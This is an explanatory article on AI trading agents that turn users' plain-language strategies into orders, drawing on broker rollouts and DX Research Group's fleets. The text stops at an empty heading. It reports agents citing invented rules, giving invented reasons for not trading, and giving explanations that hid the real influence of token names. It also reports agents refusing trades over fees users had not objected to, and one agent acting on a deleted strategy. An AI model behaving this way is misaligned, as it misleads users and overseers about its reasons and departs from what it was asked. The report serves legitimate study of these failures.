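# Safety of AI trading agents that follow user-written strategies

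## What these agents are and where they trade

A trading agent is a language model and its supporting software, which together decide on and submit orders without a person choosing each one. The user describes a strategy in ordinary language, funds an account and leaves the agent to trade. Brokers began offering these agents to retail customers in 2026. Their safety depends on every step between the user's instructions and the completed trade, because a mistake there costs money and usually can't be undone.

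At Robinhood, a US brokerage, a customer names the agent, picks a model made by OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which these ranged from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to standing tasks that Robinhood calls Loops. A Loop can check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities all night. Unless the customer has switched on a confirmation step, no person reviews an overnight order before it goes out, and the customer finds out in the morning what the agent bought.

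Computers have placed trades for their owners for decades, but in older algorithmic trading the rule itself is code. AI agents instead follow instructions written in ordinary language, such as the samples in *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, a web page from Interactive Brokers, another US broker. One sample is "Close any stock position that falls 15% below my cost basis." A programmer could write this as a line of code that sells when the current price is below 85% of the purchase price. The code would give the same answer every time, and anyone could read it beforehand and know when it would sell. Another sample is "Manage my AI leaders watchlist with the top 10 AI-theme stocks, refreshed weekly." This can't be translated directly into code because it doesn't specify which companies have an AI theme, how to rank them, or how much of each to buy. The model has to make those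 choices, and it may choose differently the next week. Even the simple rule changes when an agent follows it, because the model has to interpret the sentence correctly on every run, while code would apply the rule exactly.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, makes a similar distinction. Conventional quantitative systems typically use a model to predict a price or a return, while agents built on language models often run a loop in which they take in market information, store past experience, reason towards a decision, execute it and adjust to the outcome. Of the 185 studies, 80 tested a system that produced tradable actions and measured how those actions turned out in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. The other 105 cover background topics such as forecasting models and specialised tools.

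### From instruction to settled trade

An order from a trading agent goes through the same stages whichever company runs the service. It starts with the **mandate**, everything the user has told the agent to do and not to do. The mandate includes the strategy text, which is written in ordinary language, and any settings and limits the user has chosen. Software combines the mandate with current prices, the user's holdings and some recent history into a **prompt**, the text the model receives. The **model output** is a proposal, such as to buy $200 of Ford shares at the market price.

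Code then runs **pre-trade checks** on the proposal, and any of them can reject it. Typical checks are whether the account holds enough cash and whether the user has allowed this asset. If the order passes, the software sends it to a broker, an exchange or a blockchain (**submission**). At **settlement** the money and the asset change hands, and after that the only remedy is another trade at the current price. The **trace** is the linked record of all these stages for a single decision.

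The order path is the series of steps between the model's proposal and the market. The operating layer is wider and includes all the software between the mandate and the settled trade, except the model. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, give a practical reason for keeping the stages apart. When an agent fails to make a trade that its user expected, the model may have made a mistake, the user's strategy may have been contradictory, or a check may have correctly blocked a bad order. The account balance looks the same in all three cases, and only the trace shows which one occurred.

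How far the user can rely on an instruction also depends on the stage at which it takes effect. If the user types "never put more than $500 into one stock" into the strategy text, the instruction is soft guidance, because it is only part of the model's input and the model can fail to follow it. A hard limit applies whatever the model outputs, as when the broker's software rejects every order that would take a holding above $500.

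### Trading terms on a $1,000 account

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A market order trades at the best price available now, a limit order sets the worst price the user will accept, and a stop order takes effect only when the price reaches a trigger. Interactive Brokers accepts all three from agents, but only as orders that expire at the end of the day, so an agent told to protect a holding with a stop order has to place it again each trading day.

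Fees come out of every trade. In one 2026 crypto experiment, the fee was 2.3% a trade. At that rate, a user who spends $1,000 gets $977 worth of the asset, and selling it at an unchanged price returns about $954.50. The price has to rise by roughly 4.8% for the user to break even. Traders measure small percentages in basis points, which are hundredths of a percent, so 2.3% is 230 basis points. At 5.5 basis points, the fee on the same $1,000 purchase would be 55 cents.

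Slippage is the difference between the price expected when an order is sent and the price obtained. If the expected price is $50.00 a share and the agent pays $50.10, the slippage is 20 basis points, or about $2 on a $1,000 order. Slippage tends to grow with order size and shrink as more people trade.

Leverage is the position size divided by the money put up for it. With leverage of five, $1,000 supports a $5,000 position, and a 2% fall in price costs the user $100, a tenth of their money. Leverage is common in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. The holder does not own the asset and can bet on a fall as easily as on a rise. One side of the market makes regular payments, called funding, to the other to keep the contract's price close to the asset's. If the rate is one basis point (0.01%), the holder of a $5,000 position pays or receives 50 cents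 each time.

Liquidation is the forced closing of a leveraged position whose losses have used up most of the money supporting it. With leverage of five, a 20% fall would wipe out the whole $1,000, but the exchange closes the position before that. If it requires the user's remaining money to stay above 0.4% of the position's value, it closes the position after a fall of about 19.7%, and if it requires 5%, after a fall of about 15.8%. The user then gains nothing if the price recovers, even an hour later.

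Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. An account that grows from $1,000 to $1,200 and then drops to $900 has a drawdown of 25%, although its owner has lost only 10% of the deposit.

### Who offers trading agents

Most brokers that support AI trading agents let customers connect an AI assistant they already use, generally through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that links AI applications to outside tools. Robinhood now also hosts the agent itself, so the customer needs no technical skill.

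On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers link their own agents to a dedicated account, at first only to trade shares (Robinhood, 2026). Its examples included an agent that looks for oversold stocks, buys them and sells when they recover. Roberts reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by late September. That week, the company began giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to agents it hosts, but nobody has yet published how many customers use one. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on the platform. That would be about 200 a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and account data as well as trades.

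Interactive Brokers moved from supervised to unsupervised trading in under five months. When it announced a link to Anthropic's Claude on 1 June, clients approved every trade (Interactive Brokers, 2026). In October it introduced Autonomous Trading. *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that connected AI platforms can now weigh opportunities against natural-language instructions and submit orders without the client approving each one. Agents can monitor more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds, according to the October release (Interactive Brokers, 2026), but the Interactive Brokers page says they can trade only eligible stocks and equity options, bought with cash set aside for the purpose. They cannot borrow or sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope that the price falls). Joint, retirement and margin accounts do not qualify.

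The online brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let users connect agents. According to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026), Coinbase launched its service in June, and the German broker Scalable Capital later opened its platform to the main AI assistants for portfolio analysis and starting trades. Charles Schwab has gone more slowly, with a limited pilot that connects a single AI model and bars it from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). Schwab outlined the pilot on 15 October and plans to add clients and models in the coming months.

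### The two DX fleets

None of these companies has published a detailed record of what its customers' agents do. The fullest public evidence comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that ran two large fleets of trading agents in 2026 and reported the results in its own papers.

Its first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, was a 21-day tournament with real money. Users deposited ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into vaults, which are blockchain programs that hold funds under fixed rules. Each vault had one agent, and the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend largely on attention. Users could write strategies, set five sliders for preferences such as trade size and risk, pause the agent or withdraw unspent funds, but they could not pick trades themselves. Every few minutes the software called the model, which had to respond with exactly one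 action: buy, sell or observe. The laboratory kept the model, the prompt template and the checks unchanged throughout, so differences between agents came mainly from their users' strategies and settings and their own trading histories.

The second fleet, DXAP, traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. It used the same five sliders and free-text strategies, but most of its accounts were paper trading, which simulates trades at live prices without real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two fleets.

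| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August, and still running |
| Agents | 3,505 funded vaults, 3,454 of them active | 500 to 599 in all, 91 to 117 active at once |
| Market | 12 memecoins on the Base blockchain | About 100 perpetual futures on Hyperliquid |
| Money | Real: about 5,000 ETH | Mostly paper accounts starting at $10,000 |
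| Model | One, Qwen3-235B | Several, mostly Qwen3.7-plus |
| Timing | About every 5 minutes | Every 15 minutes to 4 hours, plus triggers the agent sets |
| Fee | 230 basis points per swap | 4.5 to 14.5 basis points per side, depending on the date |
| Activity | 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 blockchain actions | 231,638 decision turns, 14,596 executed orders |

The laboratory has an interest in the outcome because it builds operating layers, and its central claim is that the operating layer determines how agents behave. But it also reports that DXAP lost money, claims no trading edge for either fleet, and has retracted three of its earlier findings. Outsiders can check Terminal Pro's trades on a public blockchain, but they have to rely on aggregate figures for DXAP because the raw records identify users.

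The paper accounts also traded under easier conditions than a real exchange, so real users with the same agents would probably have done worse. Barton and colleagues disclose that the simulation charged no slippage or funding and liquidated losing positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid would have. DXAP included a small real-money book with 5,035 executed orders, but it came from only six users, with positions from $14 to $2,000.

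Both fleets differ considerably from a brokerage account. An agent at Interactive Brokers cannot borrow, so it cannot suffer the liquidations that DXAP's agents did, and few people buying shares pay anything near 2.3% a trade. The findings about losses therefore need care when applied to shares. The findings about how a model handles a written strategy should apply more readily, since a Robinhood customer typing a Loop also relies on a model to turn words into orders.

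### Three safety questions

Anyone about to fund one of these accounts has three questions to ask. The first is whether the agent does what the user meant, since a strategy can seem clear to the person who wrote it and still leave the model to decide which stocks to buy and when to sell them. The second is how much the user can lose if the agent gets it wrong. In a cash account, the user can't lose more than the deposit, but fees and leverage affect how fast the money goes, and an agent can make many trades in one night. The third is how anyone could know beforehand, when the model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, under new market conditions.

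## How a written strategy becomes an order

Suppose a user deposits $1,000 and types, "Be careful, buy dips in chip stocks, never more than a third in one name, get out if it turns." A human broker would ask several questions before trading on that, but trading software often has to turn it into orders without asking any. Developers have three main ways of doing this. Some put the sentence into the model's prompt every time the agent runs. Some have a model convert it once into numerical limits. Others store it as a file of rules that ordinary code compares with prices. The choice affects where the user's meaning can get lost and whether anyone can notice before the agent trades.

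### What the sentence leaves open

The rule "never more than a third in one name" is ambiguous because the user could mean a third of the money invested or a third of the whole account, including cash. If the user means the money invested, the agent can never start, because the first share it buys would be 100% of that money. If the user means the whole account, the agent can apply the limit to purchases, but it is still unclear what it should do when a rising price pushes a holding above a third. For example, if a $333 holding in a $1,000 account doubles to $666, the account grows to $1,333 and the holding makes up about half of it, even though the agent has bought nothing more.

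To follow a strategy that says "chip stocks", an agent needs a list of companies that count as chip stocks. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) describes two chip funds that had nearly identical losses on Friday 4 December but ended the week far apart because they held different companies. An agent that picks its own list could end up with either result.

"Buy the dip" can mean many different trades. *Hold the Dip* (2025), a study by the investment firm AQR, tested 196 versions of the strategy. According to Evidence Investor, the versions varied in the size of the fall (5% to 20%), the period over which it was measured (a week to a year), and how long the investor then held on (a month to five years). More than 60% of the versions gave worse returns for their risk than holding the S&P 500.

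A sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is much more exact but still ambiguous. It tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day." If the stock stays 3% down for four hours and the agent checks every 15 minutes, "every time" could mean one purchase for $100 or sixteen totaling $1,600.

"Get out if it turns" is the hardest part, because the same prices can look like a dip or a turn. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that chip stocks fell by more than 10% in October and again in November. On 2 December the main chip index lost another 2.59% but was still up 35.9% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). That is a dip over one day, looks like a turn over two months, and is still a gain over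 the year, so the user's sentence could have justified buying, selling or doing nothing that day.

Code cannot test "be careful", so the user has to replace it with something testable, such as a cash reserve. The table shows one way to make all five phrases testable.

| Phrase | A version that code can check | What remains judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | Keep 10% of the account in cash and spend at most $100 per purchase | Whether this is a bad week to buy anything |
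| Buy dips | Buy when a stock is at least 5% below its highest close in 20 trading days | Whether the company deserved the fall |
| In chip stocks | Buy only from a list of ten companies that the user has approved | Whether a company still belongs on the list |
| Never more than a third in one name | Reject any purchase that would take a holding above a third of the account, cash included | Whether to sell some of a holding that grows past a third |
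| Get out if it turns | Sell a holding once it is 15% below its purchase price | Whether the industry's prospects have changed |

The user's sentence doesn't include any of these numbers, so someone has to choose them. The three designs differ in who chooses them and when.

### Text placed in the prompt

In DX Terminal Pro, the model read the user's words again on every run. Before each call, software inserted the user's latest settings and strategies into a template, along with market data, the agent's holdings and recent actions, its trading limits and the current time. Barton and colleagues published condensed excerpts from the final version of this template.

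The five settings were Trading Activity, Asset Risk Preference, Trade Size, Holding Style and Diversification, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The software passed them to the model as numbers, sometimes with an extra sentence. At a risk preference of 4 or 5, it added that new launches and rarely traded tokens were valid candidates. At 1 or 2, it added a preference for tokens with some track record, and at 3 it added neither. A user who wanted the agent to "be careful" could choose a risk preference of 1, but the model would then receive only "1 / 5" and some advice about track records, with nothing about how much of the user's money it could lose.

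Users gave each strategy a high, medium or low priority and an expiry date. The template included an instruction for the model to treat only active strategies as binding. If our user enters the whole sentence as one strategy that expires on Friday, the limit of a third expires along with the instruction to get out.

When instructions clashed, the model was supposed to follow this order of precedence:

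1. Validity constraints, such as the available balance and the required output format
2. High-priority strategies
3. Medium-priority strategies
4. The five settings
5. Low-priority suggestions

The template then narrowed the second level, so that high-priority text took priority over the settings only when it called for an immediate action, such as "buy now," or a triggered action, such as "when price drops Y%." The model therefore had to classify each high-priority instruction as an immediate action, a triggered action, a restriction ("only buy X") or a hold rule ("never sell X"). Restrictions and hold rules still applied, but as checks before a trade.

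If our user marks the sentence as high priority, "buy dips" and "get out if it turns" are triggered actions, and the limit of a third is a restriction. "Be careful" fits none of the four kinds. On a run with no dip, two instructions in the template also conflict. Under one, the agent observes whenever it is complying with an active restriction. Under the other, it trades normally on its settings while it waits for a trigger. The published excerpts contain no rule for choosing between them, so the model has to decide.

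The template also required the model to read the user's constraints literally and forbade it to invent numerical thresholds. This is a sensible defence against a model that adds its own rules, but it doesn't work well with "buy dips," because the model can't buy a dip without deciding how big a fall counts as one. The design doesn't store that decision as a rule. About five minutes later, the model reads the same words again, with its recent actions as context and an explicit warning not to treat them as precedent. It could therefore treat a 4% fall as a dip at 10:00 but not at 10:05.

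In each run, the model took one action through a tool call, a structured request that software can carry out. It attached a one- or two-line note naming the strategy or setting it was following and the main market signal.

One of the pre-trade checks on that request was a hard limit on trade size, which users could set from 5% to 100% of the ETH available in the vault. The limit applied to each trade, so it could not enforce the user's instruction "never more than a third," which is about the total holding. With the limit at 33%, an agent with $1,000 can spend $330 on a token and then 33% of the remaining $670 on the same token. After two purchases, about 55% of the money, before fees, is in one token, and the agent has broken no hard limit.

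The big advantage of putting the user's text in the prompt is that the model receives all of it. An instruction such as "be careful" may then influence the decision, and the model can take into account why a price fell. The disadvantage is that nobody can read the agent's definition of a dip beforehand, because it has no fixed one.

### Text parsed once into limits

A system can instead interpret the text once, during setup, and store the result as numbers. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test framework where an agent manages a simulated $1 million portfolio of S&P 500 shares. The user can choose a preset word, which code translates into fixed limits. "Conservative" allows at most 5% of the portfolio in one company and at most 30 companies, and keeps 10% in cash. "Balanced" allows up to 10% per company and up to 20 companies, with no cash reserve. "Aggressive" allows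 up to 25% per company and up to 10 companies.

The user can also write a description in their own words, such as the paper's example "a cautious retiree." A language model must then fill in the same fields and give a confidence score. If the score is low or the text is contradictory, the software flags the problem and uses the balanced limits. After setup, code enforces the limits regardless of what the share-picking model proposes.

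These limits look quite different in dollars.

| Mandate | Most in one company | Loss on $1,000 if that holding halves |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | $25 |
| Balanced | 10% | $50 |
| Aggressive | 25% | $125 |
| The user's "a third" | 33% | $167 |

Our user's sentence is hard for this parser to interpret. "Be careful" suggests the conservative preset, but a limit of a third is looser than even the aggressive one. The parser might enter 33% and ignore "be careful," or enter 5% and ignore the number. It might also wrongly treat the two as contradictory and fall back to 10%. "Never more than a third" is a maximum, so an agent that puts at most 5% in each company follows both instructions.

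These limits have no field for a dip, an industry or a turn in the market, so the rest of the sentence could reach the agent only as text in a prompt, with all the problems of soft guidance. A user who sees that the software has accepted the mandate could easily assume it has accepted the whole sentence.

Whether "balanced" is a safe fallback depends on who wrote the unclear text. For someone who wanted to take large risks, it tightens the limits. For the cautious retiree, it doubles the maximum holding in one company and removes the cash reserve, so misunderstanding a request for caution produces a riskier portfolio. The fallback is reasonable in a benchmark, because every run needs some mandate and nobody loses real money. It is a poor choice for a funded account, where the software should ask the user instead.

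If no answer comes, the software could apply the strictest limits that fit any plausible reading. For example, combining the lowest figures from the three presets gives 5% per company and at most 10 companies, which leaves at least half the account in cash. That limits the loss, but none of the presets describes such a portfolio.

The confidence score doesn't solve the problem either. It comes from the same model that read the text, so a misreading with a high score isn't stopped. Cai and colleagues ran their main experiments with the balanced preset, so their results include no error rate for the free-text parser.

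### Text turned into rules that code evaluates

AllPath goes further and turns the trading decisions themselves into rules. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a personal trading agent that has run on a paper account since August 2026. Each strategy is a readable file with four main parts:

- **Thesis:** why the user holds the position, in ordinary language.
- **Rules:** conditions for buying and selling, each with an action.
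- **Authorization:** what happens when a rule fires. "Notify" sends the user a message, "confirm" queues an order for approval, and "auto" places the order within the risk limits. A further label, "hard," marks a rule as mechanical, with no discretion for the agent.
- **Status:** whether the system is monitoring the strategy. It watches only files marked "active."

The software saves a new version of the file after every change and shows the user and the model the same text. During market hours, code compares the rules with live prices every 15 to 60 minutes, and no model is involved when a rule fires.

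Zhang's sample file is for Nvidia. It has the system buy $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205, sell everything below $170, and sell 30% of the holding after a gain of more than 40%. Our user's sentence could go into the same format, with one file for each approved company. For a stock whose recent high is $200, a simplified version would be:

```
thesis: Chip demand stays strong. Buy short falls.
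        Leave if the trend breaks.
authorization: confirm
status: active

buy-dip:  price < 190 and position_weight < 0.23
          -> buy $100
get-out:  price < 161
          -> sell all
```

The user can now see what "dip" and "turns" will mean before the agent trades, and can object to either number. The limit in the first rule is 0.23, or 23% of the account, because the condition applies before the purchase. If the holding is just under 23% of a $1,000 account, buying another $100 raises it to just under a third. If the limit were 0.33, the same purchase could raise the holding to almost 43%.

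"Be careful" now means only a small purchase size and an approval step. The approval step adds a check, but it can delay an exit marked "confirm" while the price may keep falling. The fixed prices will also go out of date. If the stock climbs to $300, the rule won't trigger on any fall that stops above $190, including a drop of 30%. The user also wrote "dips" in the plural, but AllPath turns off each rule after it fires, and the user has to switch it back on by hand. This prevents the sixteen purchases in one afternoon, but the user will miss the next dip if they forget.

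Some instructions stay in the thesis, where code never tests them. In the Nvidia file, the reasons for abandoning the position include weaker demand for AI chips, which is a matter of judgment, and data-centre revenue growth below 15% for two quarters in a row. Code could test the revenue condition, but AllPath's rules work on prices and indicators, so the condition is only text for the user and the model to read.

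The translation into rules can also go wrong in ways that are hard to spot. One of AllPath's files gave the weight limit as 12, meaning 12%, but the target weight as 0.2, meaning 20%. On the target's scale, 12 means 1,200%, which no holding could reach, so the limit could never stop a purchase. The agent's nightly review found the mistake. Another time, all four live strategies were left in "draft" status for days. Their files contained stop-losses, which every page displayed normally, but nothing was monitoring the prices.

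### Does the code do what the user described?

In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) measured how often models make this kind of mistake when they turn a description into a trading program. They generated 800 strategies as code and had a model rewrite each one in traders' slang. The models under test then wrote programs from the slang. The researchers ran each new program and the original on the same Bitcoin prices and compared what the two did in every 15-minute period.

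The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, reproduced the original behaviour exactly in 57.5% of a subset of 200 tasks. In another 27.5%, its program ran without errors, but the program's position differed from the intended one in more than a tenth of the periods when either it or the original program held or targeted a position. Wang and colleagues call these silent failures because nothing alerts the user.

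Some of the failures would matter a lot for the instruction "get out if it turns." In one kind, the program reset its stop price at every step. If the user buys at $100 and wants to sell after a 10% fall, the stop should stay at $90. If the program instead moves it to 10% below the latest price each time, the stock can slide from $100 to $70 in $2 steps without ever reaching the stop.

Asking another model to read the code didn't help. Wang and colleagues used the automated judge from *QuantCode-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that also tests whether models can turn trading ideas into working code. The judge accepted all 55 of Opus 5.5's silent failures. It did reject all seven programs that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong description, so it could detect code written for a different strategy, but it missed mistakes in code written for the right one.

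These rates probably don't apply directly to AllPath. Its rules are mostly simple price comparisons, while many MintEval strategies depend on tracking an entry price or a waiting period over many steps. But MintEval was also easier than real use in one way, because every description had to include all the necessary numbers, whereas our user's sentence contains only "a third." The results are a good reason to run a translated strategy on past prices and show the user the trades it would have made, since someone reading the code can miss the error.

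### Judgment and limits in one file

Hummingbot's *Architecture*, the documentation for the open-source trading agent Condor, describes a strategy file with plain-language rules for the model to interpret and a separate block of numerical limits. Code enforces the limits, and only the user can change them. Before each run, code checks the day's losses and the drawdown, and does not call the model if either exceeds its limit. Otherwise, it builds a prompt from the strategy, the current positions and a journal of recent decisions.

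This suits our example fairly well. The model can interpret "be careful" and judge the reasons for a fall, while the user sets maximum losses as numbers. But the user still has to put each instruction in the right block. Hummingbot's sample file puts the rule "Pause trading if funding rate exceeds 0.1% against position" among the plain-language instructions, where it is only soft guidance, even though code could easily check it.

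The names of the limits can also mislead. Condor has a maximum position size in dollars, and our user might set it to $333 to keep at most a third of their money in any one asset. But the code applies this limit to the total of all open positions, so the agent could never have more than $333 invested. That error is safe, but the agent would not be applying the limit the user intended.

### Contradictions and missing terms

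A mandate can contradict itself even when each part is clear. Barton and colleagues give the example of a user who asks in text for a permanent hold but chooses a short holding style in the settings. Under Terminal Pro's order of precedence, the result depends on the text's priority label, which the user may hardly have thought about. The agent should hold if the text is medium priority, which ranks above the settings, but follow the short holding style if the text is low priority, which ranks below them. Users can't assume that another system will resolve the conflict the same way, since Barton and colleagues found that text prevailed over settings in one of the laboratory's two fleets and settings prevailed over text in the other.

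The contradiction in our example is harder to see. Suppose the agent buys at $189 and the price then falls to $160. The exit rule sells everything. But $160 is also below $190, so the condition for buying a dip is still true, and a program that repeats both rules will buy the stock back at the next check. It could then keep selling and buying until the price moves or fees use up the money. AllPath avoids this by turning off a rule once it has fired. Terminal Pro's template instructed the model to wait about 40 minutes before buying back a token it had sold, but exempted high-priority triggered actions, which would include "buy dips". The template also instructed the model to avoid a round trip without a genuinely new trigger, but the model would still have to judge whether the same fall was a new dip.

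Missing terms are more common in requests such as "outperform," which gives no list of assets, no exit and no limit on losses. A model can fill these gaps, and some tests reward it for doing so. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for strategy design, rates the difficulty of requests partly by how much trading logic they leave out. In the simplest tasks, the model translates complete if-then rules that include all the numbers. In harder ones, it must infer filters and risk controls from an incomplete description. This skill is useful for drafting strategies, but if the model uses it while trading a funded account, the model has chosen the user's risk limits.

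On Terminal Pro, users who specified exit conditions or changes to parameters finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. This fits the simple point that an agent can follow an exit rule only if it has one, but it is weak evidence that precise wording makes money. The laboratory didn't assign users to these groups at random, and people who write exact instructions may know more about trading. Its later paper also gives the same multiple for a different comparison, against the median.

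### When the software should ask

Barton and colleagues argue that the software should catch incomplete and contradictory mandates before the agent starts trading. This timing is right because the user is still at the screen. If the agent asks a question at three in the morning, the user may not answer until the market has moved.

The agent should ask about a vague word when different answers would lead to different orders. Asking about every vague word would make it useless, and many users want it to exercise some judgment. If a user writes "large chip companies" and every reasonable list includes the stock the agent plans to buy, it doesn't need to settle the exact list yet. For "dip" and "turns," the software could run two or three definitions on recent prices and show the user where the results differ. The 2 December fall would be a good test, since the agent would buy under a rule based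 on one day and sell under a rule based on the previous two months.

If a strategy doesn't say which assets the agent can trade, how much it can put into each, when it should sell, or how much the user is prepared to lose, the agent should ask, whatever recent prices look like. The software should repeat the answers in dollars. A user can correct "No purchase will take one company above $333 of your $1,000, but a holding can grow past that if its price rises" much more easily than a weight of 0.33.

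While waiting for the user's reply, an agent with a new account can hold off trading. If it already holds chip stocks, stopping everything would also switch off its exit rules, as happened with AllPath's four draft strategies. It is safer to make no new purchases and keep the existing exit rules running.

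## How agents misread strategies

Clarifying a strategy before trading starts prevents some mistakes, but a running agent can still misread a clear instruction. DX Research Group saw this repeatedly when it tested Terminal Pro before launch. It revised its prompt 24 times over about three weeks, ran test fleets of about 2,000 agents, and compared wordings on 3,000 saved market situations. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning and labelled what had driven each decision. Barton and colleagues describe five failures that these tests exposed. Some of the percentages they report come from the labels and so include any mistakes the labelling model made.

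### Failures in testing

In early tests, the agents justified 57% of their sales with rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2." The likely cause was law-like wording in the prompt combined with the list of past decisions that each agent received. Once an agent had sold a token under "Rule A," its next prompt could include that decision, which then looked like a precedent. The rate fell to 3% after the laboratory removed the law-like wording, told the model that past decisions were only context, and forbade invented thresholds and named rules. Because these changes worked together, the result doesn't show which of them mattered most. When an agent sells a token because of an invented rule, the user pays 2.3% for a sale they didn't ask for and another 2.3% to buy the token back.

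Agents also refused to trade because of fees, which were the main reason for 32.5% of their decisions to observe. This was apparently because the 2.3% fee appeared before any information about the market. The share fell below 10% after the laboratory put the fee next to the information that these tokens typically moved by 10% to 50% a day. Users had asked for an agent that traded, and nothing in their strategies told it to stop because of fees. Still, it's debatable whether the refusals were bad for users. The median vault in the live tournament ended with about 49% of its starting value, according to Barton and colleagues' later paper, so many users would have done better with an agent that never traded.

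A third problem was that the model treated loose numbers as targets. To make the Trading Activity setting work, the laboratory added a minimum share of runs on which an agent at each level should observe instead of trading. Agents at level 5, meant to be the most active, then traded on 8.3% of runs, compared with 10.7% at level 3 and 12.9% at level 4. The laboratory replaced the numbers with comparative wording, and the levels returned to the correct order. In the live tournament, agents traded on 2.8% of runs at level 1 and 16.8% at level 5.

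The phrase "allocate up to 33%" caused the same kind of mistake. Some agents took it to mean that every holding should be 33% and kept trading back towards that figure. This could easily happen to the user who wrote "never more than a third in one name." If a token makes up 20% of a $1,000 account, it is within the user's limit and the agent doesn't need to trade. An agent that reads the limit as a target would buy another $133 of the token and pay about $3 in fees.

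Agents also misread an unusual payout. Terminal Pro regularly eliminated the token with the lowest market value, used the money left in its trading pool to buy the leading token, and compensated the eliminated token's holders from a reserve. When the token DOGPANTS crashed during one of these eliminations, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holders were due compensation. The prompt had described the crash first, and the agents treated it as proof that the investment had failed. The laboratory rewrote that part to explain the payout first, without telling agents to hold. In the affected test group, the share of capital invested later rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. Because this figure doesn't measure sales, we can't infer from it how many of the 4,938 orders the new wording would have prevented.

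A stock split can cause a similar mistake. In a two-for-one split, the share price halves and each holder ends up with twice as many shares, so the value of their holding stays the same. An agent told to sell after a 15% fall could sell everything if its prompt included the new price but not the split.

The last failure was that some agents gave elapsed time as a reason to trade. For example, an agent might note that its last trade was six ticks ago. A tick is one run of about five minutes. A list of past decisions at regular intervals can look like a schedule, and an agent that follows it extends the pattern. The laboratory added a ban on fixed schedules to the prompt and filtered repeated observations out of the agents' memory. Barton and colleagues report that the behaviour became less common in their samples but give no rate, so this fix has the weakest evidence of the five.

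### Moving one sentence

The fee problem led to a test of how much the order of a prompt matters. In version 2.8, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and agents cited it in 3% of the reasoning samples. In version 2.9, the laboratory moved the same sentence to the first paragraph, and agents cited it in 74%. Barton and colleagues report no change in the model, the wording or the market.

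The laboratory also first tried the minimum observation rates in version 2.9, and these may have led agents to look for reasons not to trade. The move may not explain the whole increase from 3% to 74%, though it probably explains more than a little of it. The test also measured what agents wrote about, which isn't quite the same as what they did.

The order of instructions in the prompt also affected the trades themselves. High-priority strategies were supposed to override the general guidance on how often to trade, but the prompt stated this exception after the guidance, and the guidance still blocked trades in 68.6% of observations. The laboratory fixed this by putting the exception first.

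*AlphaForgeBench* suggests that this sensitivity arises because the model chooses each action afresh, with no built-in tendency to stay with its previous decision. A minor difference in wording can therefore turn a hold into a trade. Conventional trading programs often include a tolerance band, which prevents a trade until the signal has changed by a certain amount.

Users can't protect themselves against this by writing more carefully, because the company decides where their text goes in the prompt and what comes before it. The company can also change the order later without changing the wording of the user's strategy.

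### Errors that survived launch

Barton and colleagues found fabrications in 13.3% of trades at the start of the 21-day tournament and 6.1% at the end. The laboratory had frozen the prompt for the tournament, so something else must have lowered the rate, such as different market conditions or changes in users' strategies. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 3% from testing, which covered only sales.

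The rate of invented reasons stayed between 41% and 54% among decisions not to trade. A typical agent ran 12 to 15 times an hour, so it would have given an invented reason for doing nothing about five to eight times an hour. Many of those decisions were probably harmless, because doing nothing was often right. But an agent could also skip an exit the user had asked for because of an invented reason, and the user would see no trade to question.

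An agent's explanation for a trade may be sensible and still not give the real reason. The laboratory rebuilt live trading situations, kept the market data but swapped the tokens' names, and tested 383 names over 18,560 model calls. Barton and colleagues report in their first paper that models chose tokens with animal names more often than others but cited market data in their explanations, so a user reading those explanations could not have known that the name made a difference.

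One of DXAP's agents opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing the strategy three weeks later. The user had done everything the interface required. Barton and colleagues treat this as a memory failure, in which old text stays in the agent's notes after the software has removed it from the current instructions.

Terminal Pro's instruction to treat only active strategies as binding was meant to prevent this, but it was only soft guidance. A stronger design would delete or mark every memory entry based on a strategy as soon as the user removes that strategy. The software could also reject any order that doesn't name an active strategy or setting. That check would catch an agent that cites the deleted strategy, as this one did, but not one that follows it while citing an active strategy or setting.

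DXAP's memory carried other errors forward, such as income that agents recorded from funding payments the simulation never made. Agents could also compact their memory files to shorten them, but 40% of compactions made the file longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to make less money (correlation −0.20). This doesn't prove that memory caused the losses, since an agent that is losing money may have more to write about.

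### When text and settings conflict

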